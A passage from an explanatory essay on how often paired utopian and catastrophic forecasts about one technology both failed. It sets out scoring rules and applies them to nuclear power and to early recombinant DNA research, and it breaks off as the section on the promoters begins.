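# How often paired utopian and catastrophic forecasts about the same technology both failed

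## What counts as a paired forecast, and when it has failed

A paired forecast is two predictions about the same technology from the same period, one utopian and one catastrophic. For example, in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that the computer was becoming "an instrument for the destruction of history". In 1983 Tom Stonier ended a book on information technology by promising a society with "everyone an aristocrat, everyone a philosopher". Kling (1990) quoted both men in *Reading "all about" computerization*, a survey of how people write about computers, and sorted them into opposed genres, technological utopianism and technological anti-utopianism.

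Nuclear power, recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from different organisms), nanotechnology and the early internet all attracted both utopian and catastrophic predictions, and artificial intelligence does so now. Both kinds of prediction about the same technology can fail. Counting how often this has happened requires first deciding which statements are forecasts and what it takes for a forecast to fail.

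### Utopian, catastrophic and deflationary forecasts

A utopian forecast is a prediction that a technology will remove a basic human limit such as scarcity, disease or war. Stonier's clearly qualifies, since he expected the post-industrial economy to "eliminate authoritarianism, war, and strife" and people to stop worrying about material resources. A catastrophic forecast is a prediction that a technology will cause mass death, social collapse or irreversible damage. Weizenbaum's fits less clearly. He argued that news databases would keep only what was easy to store, that their users would come to treat the contents as all the facts, and that all other memory would lose its standing. He didn't predict deaths, but his forecast counts as one of irreversible damage because a society cannot easily recover a past it has thrown away.

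These disputes usually have a third party, which disagrees with both camps and makes a deflationary forecast, a prediction that the technology will change little. In 2015, The 1995 Blog reprinted one from 1995 as a glaring mistake: "Video-on-demand, that killer application of communications, will remain a dream." In the current argument over AI, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls this party the skeptics and contrasts them with "transformationalists", who assume that AI will remake society but disagree about whether to welcome it.

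When the utopian and catastrophic forecasts both fail, the deflationary one may also be wrong. Theodore Modis, a prominent skeptic about accelerating progress, fitted an S-curve (growth that speeds up and then levels off) to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at about 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure today at around 92 percent. A technology can also change a great deal in ways that no camp predicted.

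Two forecasts make a pair if they meet three conditions:

- They concern the same technology. Hopes for reactors and fears of bombs do not make a pair, although both involve fission.
- They come from the same period, which in practice means within about a decade of each other and before the outcome was known. A writer who comes later has more evidence, and the comparison stops being fair.
- Each has an identifiable author, a person or a body whose words a reader can check. "People thought computers would end work" has no author, and it is easy to attribute a foolish opinion to people in general.

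### Arrival, magnitude and sign

A forecast about a technology can contain three separate claims: by what date a capability will arrive (arrival), how large its effects will be (magnitude), and whether those effects will be good or bad (sign).

Suppose that in 1980 two writers discuss a pill that would replace sleep. Both expect it to reach pharmacies by 2000, and expect half the adults in industrial countries to take it and gain about eight waking hours a day. The first writer thinks the extra hours will end poverty. The second thinks employers will take them for work, and that families and then public order will break down. Their forecasts are opposed, but they agree on when the pill will arrive and how large its effect will be. If the pill turns out to damage the heart and never reaches a pharmacy, both forecasts fail for the same reason.

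A shared premise is a claim that must be true for either forecast to come true. The two writers both assume that the pill will work and that half of all adults will take it. The second premise concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, which forecasters often fail to distinguish from invention. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Because what became the internet grew steadily, the decade in which that prediction came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

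Kling found a more general shared premise in writing about computers. Utopians and anti-utopians alike treated the social changes they foresaw as virtually certain once the technology existed and had spread, which he called a fatal flaw in both.

If the pill has a one-half chance of arriving on time, and then a one-half chance of having the predicted magnitude, the chance that either forecast comes true in full is at most one quarter, whichever sign each writer predicts. Both forecasts therefore fail at least three times in four. Even when the pill arrives on time and has the predicted magnitude, at most one writer can be fully right, because their predictions about poverty and public order cannot both come true. Joint failure is therefore not very surprising in itself, and it is more useful to know which claim made the forecasts fail.

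Public debate tends to be about whether a technology will help or harm. Fisher and Severini call the question of whether AI will transform society "analytically prior" to that one, and they complain that debate routinely drops it. They also report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, attributes the difference between technological utopians and pessimists to disposition and mood.

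### Strict and lenient scoring

On the strict reading, a forecast is right only if it came true as stated and on time. On the lenient reading, it is also right if the event came late or in a smaller amount, as long as it was the kind of event the forecaster described. Without that condition, almost any forecast would pass.

Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, applied the distinction to his own forecast. In a December 1995 magazine column, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that the internet would "in 1996 catastrophically collapse". It did not, and he ate the column in front of an audience of about 1,000. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told a mailing list of network operators that he would have counted the forecast as a success if there had been a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the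 largest outage of 1996, at the online service AOL, users lost 118 million hours. He conceded that he had been wrong but said he stood by his story.

Metcalfe's forecast that the internet would collapse failed on both a strict and a lenient reading. The AOL outage reached almost an eighth of his threshold, but it was a failure at one company rather than a collapse of the internet.

Both forecasts in a pair can fail, the utopian one can be right, the catastrophic one can be right, or both can be partly right. The table applies these four outcomes to the sleep pill.

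| What happened | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| No pill by 2000, and none since | Both failed | Both failed |
| The pill came in 2008; half of adults took it, and poverty ended | Both failed | Utopian right |
| The pill came in 1999; half of adults took it, and public order broke down | Catastrophic right | Catastrophic right |
| The pill came in 1999; a tenth of adults took it, some escaping poverty while others lost their families to endless shifts | Both failed | Both partly right |

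A verdict of "both partly right" nearly always comes from the lenient reading. Under the strict reading, a pair gets that verdict only if each forecaster made several separate claims and some of them came true on time.

None of this accounts for how confident the forecasters were. Muehlhauser points out that a person who gets half of their predictions right has done badly if they claimed 90 percent confidence and well if they claimed 50, and that the long-range forecasts he examined often didn't state a confidence level. If a forecaster did give a probability, one outcome cannot refute it. For example, the absence of a disaster is unsurprising if the forecaster gave it a 10 percent chance. A failure counts in full if the forecaster wrote as if the outcome were certain, as Kling found writers in both genres habitually did.

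Many forecasts also lack a date. The research group Arb went through 475 files of nonfiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, marking each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. According to Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally assigned these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. That is reasonable for a large collection, but for a single pair it would mean inventing the date on which the verdict depends.

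A forecast without a deadline therefore gets the label "undated" instead of a strict verdict. It can still get a lenient verdict if every reasonable interpretation gives the same answer, a test Muehlhauser suggests for vague predictions. Stonier's and Weizenbaum's forecasts do not pass. Stonier wrote of "the next century", most of which is still to come. Weizenbaum said that a supersystem would "soon" tell historians what had really happened. "Soon" has certainly passed, but people could disagree about whether a web search engine is what he had in mind. Their pair is a clear example of the form, but it is not included in the count.

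### Worst-case studies, sales pitches and warnings

Critics often count statements as failed forecasts when they were never forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes forecasts from scenarios. Under its *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a description of the future becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", while a scenario is only one of several plausible descriptions. The IPCC (2007) added that scenarios are not assigned likelihoods.

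A worst-case study is a scenario that estimates how many people would die if a particular accident happened. To turn it into a forecast, one also needs the probability of the accident. The British government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) separates these steps. Government staff first draft a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, which the document expressly distinguishes from a prediction of what is most likely. They then assess how likely the scenario is within five years and how much harm it would do.

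The best-known study of this kind in the history of technology is WASH-740, which Brookhaven National Laboratory produced in 1957 for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of American nuclear power. Its full title is *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. The official abstract describes calculations for the "worst possible" accidents at a typical reactor and a finding that such a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), the reactor would have to lose its coolant suddenly, and then the emergency cooling and the containment would both have to fail, which could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever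 know the exact figure.

If each reactor had a major accident once in a million years, a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every thousand years. In the mid-1960s a contractor working from very limited data could assure the AEC only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years, which would allow two a year in the same fleet. The two rates differ by a factor of 2,000. Any forecast of nuclear disaster depended far more on the probability of an accident than on the number of deaths, and experts knew very little about that probability.

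Readers remembered the deaths in WASH-740's example. Wellock writes that the study became the favorite reading of antinuclear critics, and Time judged that the example, despite the study's careful qualifications, had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. A critic who went on to say that a reactor *would* kill thousands made a separate forecast, which can't fairly be scored against Brookhaven.

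On the utopian side, the doubtful cases are mostly sales pitches, meant to win customers, funds or public support. Intent is hard to establish decades later, and a forecaster can be selling something and still mean it, so the test is whether the speaker said the thing would happen. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told an audience of science writers in 1954 that electricity would one day be "too cheap to meter", and critics have quoted the phrase against the industry ever since. Wellock, in *Too Cheap to Meter*, agrees with a former commissioner that probably nobody took it very seriously. But Strauss called his remarks "a few predictions" and said he was making them as a private person because a serious government body should not. The remark therefore counts as a forecast, though as his own and not the AEC's.

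Warnings are harder to judge because a person who gives one says that something terrible will happen unless people act, and hopes to be wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, held that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" and that mocking the alarmists afterwards would be the height of injustice. A warning that prompts people to prevent the predicted event is a self-defeating forecast, and counting it as an ordinary error would penalize the forecaster for giving a useful warning.

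Yet any prophet whose disaster fails to arrive can use Jonas's defense, including those who were simply mistaken. A forecast should therefore be labeled "possibly averted" only if there is evidence that people responded to the warning, before the disaster was due, with a definite action that could have prevented it. Where some places acted and others did little, comparing them gives the best evidence. A catastrophic forecast with this label still counts as failed, because the event did not occur, but its failure tells us much less about the forecaster's judgment. Metcalfe could not have used this defense, because by his own account the internet got through 1996 by luck, and the cooperation he had called for among service providers was still missing.

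### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to. For a new energy source, it might be all earlier energy sources or only those that governments funded, and the choice can change the conclusion.

A base rate is the share of a reference class in which something happened. If both forecasts had failed in six out of ten past pairs, the base rate of joint failure would be 60 percent.

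The figure is reliable only if the cases are well chosen. Muehlhauser noticed that believers in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. The difficulty of the forecasts also matters. He observes that anyone can build a good record by predicting, for example, that the world population will be above five billion in ten years, and historical forecasts seldom come with a simple baseline, such as a continued trend, that would show how hard they were.

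For predictions that run over decades, old cases are most of the evidence there is, and they have to be judged one at a time. Superforecasters have a tested record of accurate probability forecasts, but only over short periods. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large study of forecasting skill, looked one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser looked for a large and varied set of forecasts over ten years or more that someone had scored without serious flaws in the method, and did not find one. Each case that follows ends with a verdict on the strict and the lenient reading, and a statement of what both camps assumed.

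## Nuclear power

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat released when uranium or plutonium atoms split. People made confident predictions about them years before anyone built one. In 1947, Business Week said commercial atomic electricity was about five years away, according to *Nuclear Power Development* (2004), a textbook chapter on the industry's history. The magazine added that respected scientists privately expected it to provide nearly all central power within 20 years. By the mid-1970s, planners were expecting thousands of large reactors, and opponents were warning of meltdowns and a trade in bomb material.

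### Too cheap to meter

In 1954, Lewis Strauss told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter." He also predicted that those children would know great famines only as history, travel fast and with little danger, and live far longer once medicine understood aging.

Strauss did not say what would generate the electricity. The nuclear industry later argued that he had meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which still powers no commercial plant. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, pointed out that the AEC had a secret fusion program in 1954, which Strauss championed but could not discuss publicly. Strauss's son, a physicist, also thought his father had meant fusion, and *Nuclear Power Development* gives the theory "a good chance" of being right.

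Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the claim that he meant fusion. The staff had suggested material for the speech about reactors, the new Atomic Energy Act and medical isotopes. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about the phrase "too cheap to meter" and about "commercial power from atomic piles", an early term for fission reactors. He replied that the day of unmetered power might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. This reply is the best evidence that he meant fission, because the question was about fission and he accepted it. When he disclosed the fusion program in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

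Electricity companies did not believe him. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea a myth, since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill and the power station and wires would still have to be paid for. The trade journal Electrical World called it a delusion that would make bills harder to explain. The AEC itself had told Congress three months earlier only that nuclear electricity might cost about the same as conventional electricity "within a decade or two", which came true for a while in the 1970s.

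Strauss's forecast failed on both the strict and the lenient reading, because households were still paying for nuclear electricity by the unit when he died in 1974, and they still do today. The 1950s offer no clear catastrophic forecast to pair with his, since WASH-740, the AEC's 1957 accident study, described a worst case rather than predicting one. The pair worth scoring comes from the 1970s, when planners quantified their hopes for nuclear power and critics responded to the plans.

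### The forecasts for the year 2000

The best-known American forecast, in the AEC's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), gave 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 2000 as the most likely case. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a single large reactor. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article by Gielecki and Hewlett for the government's energy statistics agency, put the full range of the 1972 forecast at 825 to 1,500 GW. The United States actually had 98 GW in 2000.

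People usually quote a forecast of 2,500 GW for world nuclear capacity. Moriarty (2021), in *Global nuclear energy*, attributes it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, in 1976 and compares it with an actual 348 GW. However, Krymm and Woite, in *Estimates of Future Demand for Uranium and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Services*, listed 2,500 GW as the top of a 1975 range that excluded the Soviet bloc and other centrally planned economies. By the time they wrote, in 1976, they had already cut the range to 1,500 to 1,800 GW. The IAEA's highest forecasts were slightly older. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, expected 3,600 GW, or 5,300 GW if cost were the only obstacle.

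| Forecast for 2000 | Area | Expected capacity (GW) | Multiple of the actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | United States | 1,200 | 12 |
| Goodman and Krymm, 1975 | World without mainland China | 3,600 | 10 |
| IAEA and OECD, 1975 | Market economies | 2,000–2,500 | 6–7 |
| Krymm and Woite, 1976 | Market economies | 1,500–1,800 | 4–5 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World | 1,030–1,650 | 3–5 |

The multiples for the market economies understate the forecasts' error, because the actual 348 GW includes reactors in countries the forecasts excluded.

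Planners reached these totals by extending the past growth of electricity demand into the future, then deciding how much of the new capacity would be nuclear. Goodman and Krymm wrote, with some irony, that decades of steady growth had led to "a firm belief" that electricity consumption would go on rising by 7 to 8 percent a year until the end of the century, a rate that doubles demand every nine or ten years. To estimate the nuclear share, they reasoned that on cost alone almost every new station meant to run around the clock should be nuclear from 1980 on. After allowing for financing, licensing and public opinion, they estimated that nuclear plants would make up close to 40 percent of the world's electric capacity by 2000.

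Extending a past trend gives planners little warning of a change. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-term American energy forecasts, describes how a forecaster named Starr noticed that the share of the country's energy used to make electricity had grown by 2.6 percent a year for decades, and extended the curve to about 50 percent in 2000. The actual share was 33 percent. The growth had to slow at some point because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, but Starr did not consider where.

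Success also led forecasters to raise their estimates. Resources for the Future, a research institute, observed in the late 1960s that the high end of each Atomic Energy Commission forecast tended to become the low end of the next. American forecasts of the country's nuclear capacity in 1980 rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971. The country had about 50 GW at the start of 1979, so the 1962 forecast, the lowest in the series, was the most accurate.

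Gielecki and Hewlett report that growth in American electricity use then slowed, from 8.3 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to 2.9 percent a year over the next two decades. From 1972 to 2000, growth of 8.3 percent a year would have multiplied demand by about nine, while growth of 2.9 percent would have slightly more than doubled it. Slower growth could therefore explain an overestimate by a factor of about four. The AEC's forecast was too high by a factor of twelve, so nuclear power must also have won a much smaller share of the market than planners expected.

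The oil crisis of 1973 contributed to both failures, although planners at first thought it would help nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel cost at most a quarter as much per unit of electricity as fuel oil at the new prices. Their calculation left out the effect of expensive oil on energy demand. Craig and colleagues describe how higher prices made the American economy more efficient, and energy use stopped rising in step with output. By the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, American utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine more.

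Construction costs reduced nuclear power's share of what remained. Utilities that began plants in 1966 and 1967 expected to pay $298 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars and without interest, but paid $623. Those that began in 1976 and 1977 expected to pay $794 but paid $2,132. Estimates made when a plant was 90 percent complete were still about 14 percent too low on average. Gielecki and Hewlett blame, among other things, a jump to very large reactors before anyone had much experience with small ones, custom designs that prevented savings from repetition, and changes that regulators required after accidents.

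Some of the planners rejected this economic explanation. In a 1980 IAEA article also titled *Nuclear Power Development*, Krymm and Charpentier wrote that reactors were still a cheaper way to supply a grid than imported oil, and usually cheaper than coal. They attributed the fall in world orders, from 52 reactors in 1974 to nine in 1978, to "human and political factors". That explanation fits some countries, one of which had refused to let a finished plant operate. Opposition also raised costs, as Moriarty notes, so the two explanations overlap. But in the United States, the deferrals of 1974 came five years before the country's first major reactor accident and just as demand growth dropped. Utilities that no longer needed new power stations had little reason to order reactors, which were the most expensive kind to build.

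### Predicted and actual accidents

WASH-740 assumed a reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city, as Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, pointed out. The reactor was also small by later standards. When Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s, the results were worse because power reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The worst case rose from 3,400 deaths to 45,000, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

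In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's safety work, published an estimate of how often to expect such accidents. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen traced the chains of equipment failures that could lead to an accident and estimated the probability of each. The team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, so a fleet of 100 reactors could expect one meltdown every two centuries. It expected most meltdowns to cause few immediate deaths, and judged other hazards about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people in a short time. Its worst case, often quoted by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, was 3,300 prompt deaths. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, disputed the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977).

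Two years later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By 1985 the NRC had put the chance of "another severe accident in the next twenty years" at about 50-50, according to a commissioner quoted by the watchdog group POGO. The NRC defined a severe accident as one that substantially damages the core, whether or not it harms anyone outside. The United States had about 100 reactors, so 20 years came to about 2,000 reactor-years. An even chance over that period implies about one severe accident every 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times Rasmussen's rate.

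No American power reactor has had a severe accident since, but that does not make a 50-50 forecast a failure. The lack of an accident counts more strongly against *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, a May 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times that described "a high likelihood of a core meltdown" in the United States within 20 years.

People had also acted on the warnings. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules and kept several plants shut until their owners complied. Gielecki and Hewlett cite a private study in which average staffing at a large plant rose from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. Emergency shutdowns fell from 7.4 per reactor in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. The American forecast therefore counts as "possibly averted", but the predicted accident had only an even chance of happening, so it might not have occurred even without these measures.

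In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and caught fire. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from around 4,000 among the most heavily exposed people to tens of thousands when researchers include very small doses across Europe. Researchers can't count these deaths directly because so many people die of cancer from other causes. In 2011, a tsunami cut off cooling at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Radiation killed nobody in the following weeks, and the Japanese government has since attributed one cancer death to it. The evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mainly among old and sick people.

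These three accidents destroyed or badly damaged five cores. Rasmussen's rate would predict one such core in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that the world's power reactors have run. The observed rate is about one core in 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident in 6,700 if Fukushima counts once. Three events are a small sample, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet type with weaknesses that the American designs in Rasmussen's study did not share. Without Chernobyl, two accidents and four cores remain, still more than his rate would predict. His team's forecast of consequences was more accurate, as two of the three accidents caused no quick deaths from radiation.

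### The plutonium economy

Ordinary reactors use less than 1 percent of the energy in uranium. A breeder reactor turns much of the rest into plutonium, which reprocessing plants can separate from the used fuel so that power stations can burn it as new fuel. Krymm and Charpentier wrote that breeders would make nuclear fuel resources "practically unlimited". This was the serious version of Strauss's promise to end energy scarcity, and engineers at the time had reasons to believe it.

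Plutonium can also be used to make bombs. Opponents warned of a plutonium economy, in which industry would ship tonnes of it between factories and reactors every year, within reach of thieves and of governments that wanted weapons. One analyst in the 1970s estimated that one reload of mixed plutonium and uranium fuel might contain enough plutonium for about 50 bombs. In 1976 Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution advised against relying on plutonium for energy if there was any reasonable alternative.

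The unlimited fuel that promoters forecast and the large-scale plutonium economy that opponents feared both depended on breeder reactors. Goodman and Krymm's main case for 2000 included 856 GW of breeders, more than twice the capacity of all the reactors the world actually had that year. According to an IAEA article of 1976, planners also expected to begin reusing plutonium in ordinary reactors around 1981. But about a year after his paper with Goodman, Krymm wrote another with Woite that assumed breeders would supply only 5 percent of capacity in 2000, or between 75 and 90 GW. The industry built only a handful of breeders.

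The plutonium economy failed to arrive even where governments wanted it, so cost probably did more than the warnings to prevent it. The United States gave up reprocessing partly because officials worried about weapons material, but Gielecki and Hewlett also cite economics. France and Japan kept reprocessing and kept trying to build breeders. Moriarty reports that breeders have closed one after another there and elsewhere, and describes reprocessing as complex and expensive. The main reason to pay for breeders was a shortage of uranium, which never happened.

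Forecasts about the number of nuclear-armed states are part of the same argument, though most of them concerned weapons in general and cannot be paired with hopes for power stations. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that, unless diplomacy succeeded, there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 1968 governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and most countries have since promised under it not to acquire nuclear weapons. There are nine nuclear powers today. Kennedy's forecast failed, but it fits the label "possibly averted" as well as any in this case. Civil nuclear programs did help some countries toward a bomb, as Moriarty notes, so opponents were right about that risk but overestimated how many countries would build a bomb this way.

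### How much a sevenfold shortfall matters

If critics multiplied the risk of one reactor by the number of reactors that planners promised, their totals would also be wrong when fewer were built. For example, a promoter and a critic in 1975 might both have accepted a forecast of 2,500 GW, or 2,500 reactors of one gigawatt each. The world built about 350 GW. The table uses the planners' assumption that a reactor produces 70 percent of its maximum output over a year.

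| | Forecast fleet | Actual fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors of 1 GW | 2,500 | 350 |
| Electricity per year (terawatt-hours) | 15,300 | 2,150 |
| Years between melted cores, at Rasmussen's rate | 8 | 57 |
| Years between melted cores, at the observed rate | 1.6 | 11 |

The forecast fleet would have produced about as much electricity as the whole world used in 2002. At the observed accident rate, it would have had an accident that destroyed a reactor core about every 19 months. The real fleet produces a seventh of that electricity and has a seventh as many accidents. Even if the promoter had been exactly right about each reactor's output and the critic about its risk, both totals would have been seven times too high. A larger fleet might have had a lower accident rate, because operators learn from experience, or a higher one, if reactors had spread to countries with weaker regulators.

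This arithmetic applies to the critics' forecasts of a plutonium economy, which needed hundreds of breeders, and to any long-range accident total based on the official plans. WASH-740 dealt with one reactor, and the NRC's 50-50 estimate could rest on reactors that already existed or were nearly finished, so the arithmetic doesn't apply to either.

Amory Lovins, a leading opponent of nuclear power, rejected the planners' numbers. In the 1970s he described a future in which the United States used far less energy than forecasters expected and got more and more of it from renewable sources. Craig and colleagues found that energy use in 2000 was lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible, and they name Lovins's scenario as the exception. He meant it to show what was possible, not what was likely, so it does not count as a correct forecast. But it shows that a critic in the 1970s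 could question the growth in demand that both camps usually took for granted.

### What each side got right

France is the promoters' best example. Since 1986 reactors have provided more than 70 percent of its electricity in most years. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s the country more than tripled its electricity generation while its use of fossil fuels fell. *Nuclear Power Development* lists several causes: France had little coal or oil of its own, a single utility ordered a few standard designs from a single manufacturer, and opponents had few courts or regional governments they could use to cause delays. The French grid came close to what planners had imagined for the industrial world, but its electricity was not too cheap to meter and did not come from breeder reactors.

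Chernobyl is the best example for the critics. A reactor released a large part of its radioactive contents over inhabited land, an accident of the kind described as possible in the worst-case studies, and even the lower estimates of the death toll are in the thousands. The authorities evacuated a city and have never reopened the surrounding zone to ordinary life. Yet Soviet and later Ukrainian operators kept the plant's other reactors running, the last of them until December 2000, and Ukraine still got 46 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2002.

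World nuclear output rose quickly until the late 1980s and then slowed. According to Moriarty, nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996 and had fallen to 10.3 percent by 2017. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors, and its nuclear output fell by more than 90 percent in two years. In 2026 the world produces about as much nuclear electricity as it did at its earlier peak in 2006, from roughly as many reactors. New Chinese plants have made up for closures in Europe and America, but demand for electricity has grown, so the nuclear share is now about 9 percent.

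On the strict reading, both forecasts failed. By 2000, fission had not ended energy scarcity, and neither a plutonium economy nor a series of reactor disasters with mass deaths had occurred. Critics who warned about plutonium rarely gave a deadline, but they were responding to programs that governments had planned for 2000, so that year is a fair test. On the lenient reading, both forecasts were partly right, since France partly bore out the promoters and Chernobyl partly bore out the critics. Both camps assumed that electricity demand would keep doubling every decade and that utilities would meet it with thousands of reactors, many of them breeders.

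## Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to move genes from one species into another. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making one protein. Cohen, one of the method's inventors, explained in *The Manipulation of Genes* (1975) that natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes, which is why hybrids like the Minotaur exist only in mythology.

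To make bacteria produce human insulin, for example, a biologist takes these steps:

1. Obtain the insulin gene, either from human tissue or by building it chemically.
2. Cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their main DNA. A restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA at particular points, does this and leaves "sticky" ends.
3. Mix the gene with the opened plasmid. The sticky ends join, and the ring closes with the human gene inside it.
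4. Mix the new rings with bacteria, some of which absorb them.
5. Grow those bacteria in a tank. They copy the ring whenever they divide, and if the gene has the right control signals attached, they also make insulin.

Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium whose genetics they knew best. It also lives in the human gut and swaps plasmids with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A laboratory strain that escaped might therefore settle in people and pass its new genes to other bacteria.

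### From the Berg letter to Cambridge

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to bacterial genes. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation "pre-Hiroshima" because it would be a disaster if a virus researchers were handling turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg dropped the experiment, according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*.

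In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids. They called the risk "potential rather than demonstrated". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

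About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume the research. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and sealed laboratories for the riskier work. The most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, would have to wait. The scientists also acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

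The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which physicists had founded to deal with the consequences of splitting the atom, summarized a draft that April. FAS's *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) lists four levels of laboratory safety, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, showers and decontaminating all waste. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria of which fewer than one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

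That summer, the dispute reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University was planning a $500,000 laboratory for the work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of "Frankensteins", and after public hearings the city council asked Harvard to halt construction temporarily. A panel of residents then spent several months questioning scientists. In early 1977, on the panel's advice, the city allowed the research under the NIH rules and a few of its own.

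### What the critics predicted

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped others work out the structure of DNA, came closest to an outright forecast of disaster. He wrote that "the spreading of experimental cancer may be confidently expected", but gave no date. His other famous remarks are judgments that nobody could check against events. For example, *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods* (Khan, 2008) quotes his description of genetic engineering as "an irreversible attack on the biosphere".

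Robert Sinsheimer, the head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that "knowing human frailty, these structures will escape, and there is no way to recapture ..." He was less definite about the harm they would do. As FAS quotes him, he thought that large-scale transfers of genes from higher organisms would certainly disturb those organisms' relationship with bacteria, but he wrote only that "one can imagine" bacterial viruses acquiring the ability to infect animals and plants. He gave no dates for these predictions.

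The longest warning came from Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering cancer institute in New York. In the New York Times Magazine article *New strains of life—or death*, Cavalieri (1976) imagined a technician pouring bacteria with genes from a cancer virus down a sink. In this scenario, the genes pass to ordinary E. coli in the drain, and the sewage reaches a shellfish bed. People eat the shellfish, the bacteria spread from person to person, and the genes enter human cells and cause an epidemic of cancer. In another scenario, an ant carries ordinary bacteria into a secure laboratory, where they pick up cancer genes that a scientist later inhales.

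These are scenarios, since Cavalieri did not say that they would happen or how likely they were. He came closer to a forecast elsewhere in the article, where he called accidents inevitable, citing 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years at the Army's biological warfare laboratories, and added that "only one accident is needed to endanger the future of mankind". But he did not say that an accident would destroy mankind, and he set no deadline. He was asking for a worldwide moratorium, so his article is best classed as a warning.

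FAS compared the worst case for gene splicing with that for nuclear reactors. Promoters and opponents of reactors disagreed about the maximum death toll, with figures ranging from 1,000 to 50,000, and FAS suggested that an epidemic might kill a thousand times as many. One biochemist put the chance of creating a disease-causing hybrid at one in 100 million, and many others thought an outbreak much less likely than that. As with WASH-740, the 1957 reactor study, the conclusion depended on a probability that nobody had measured.

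### What the promoters promised

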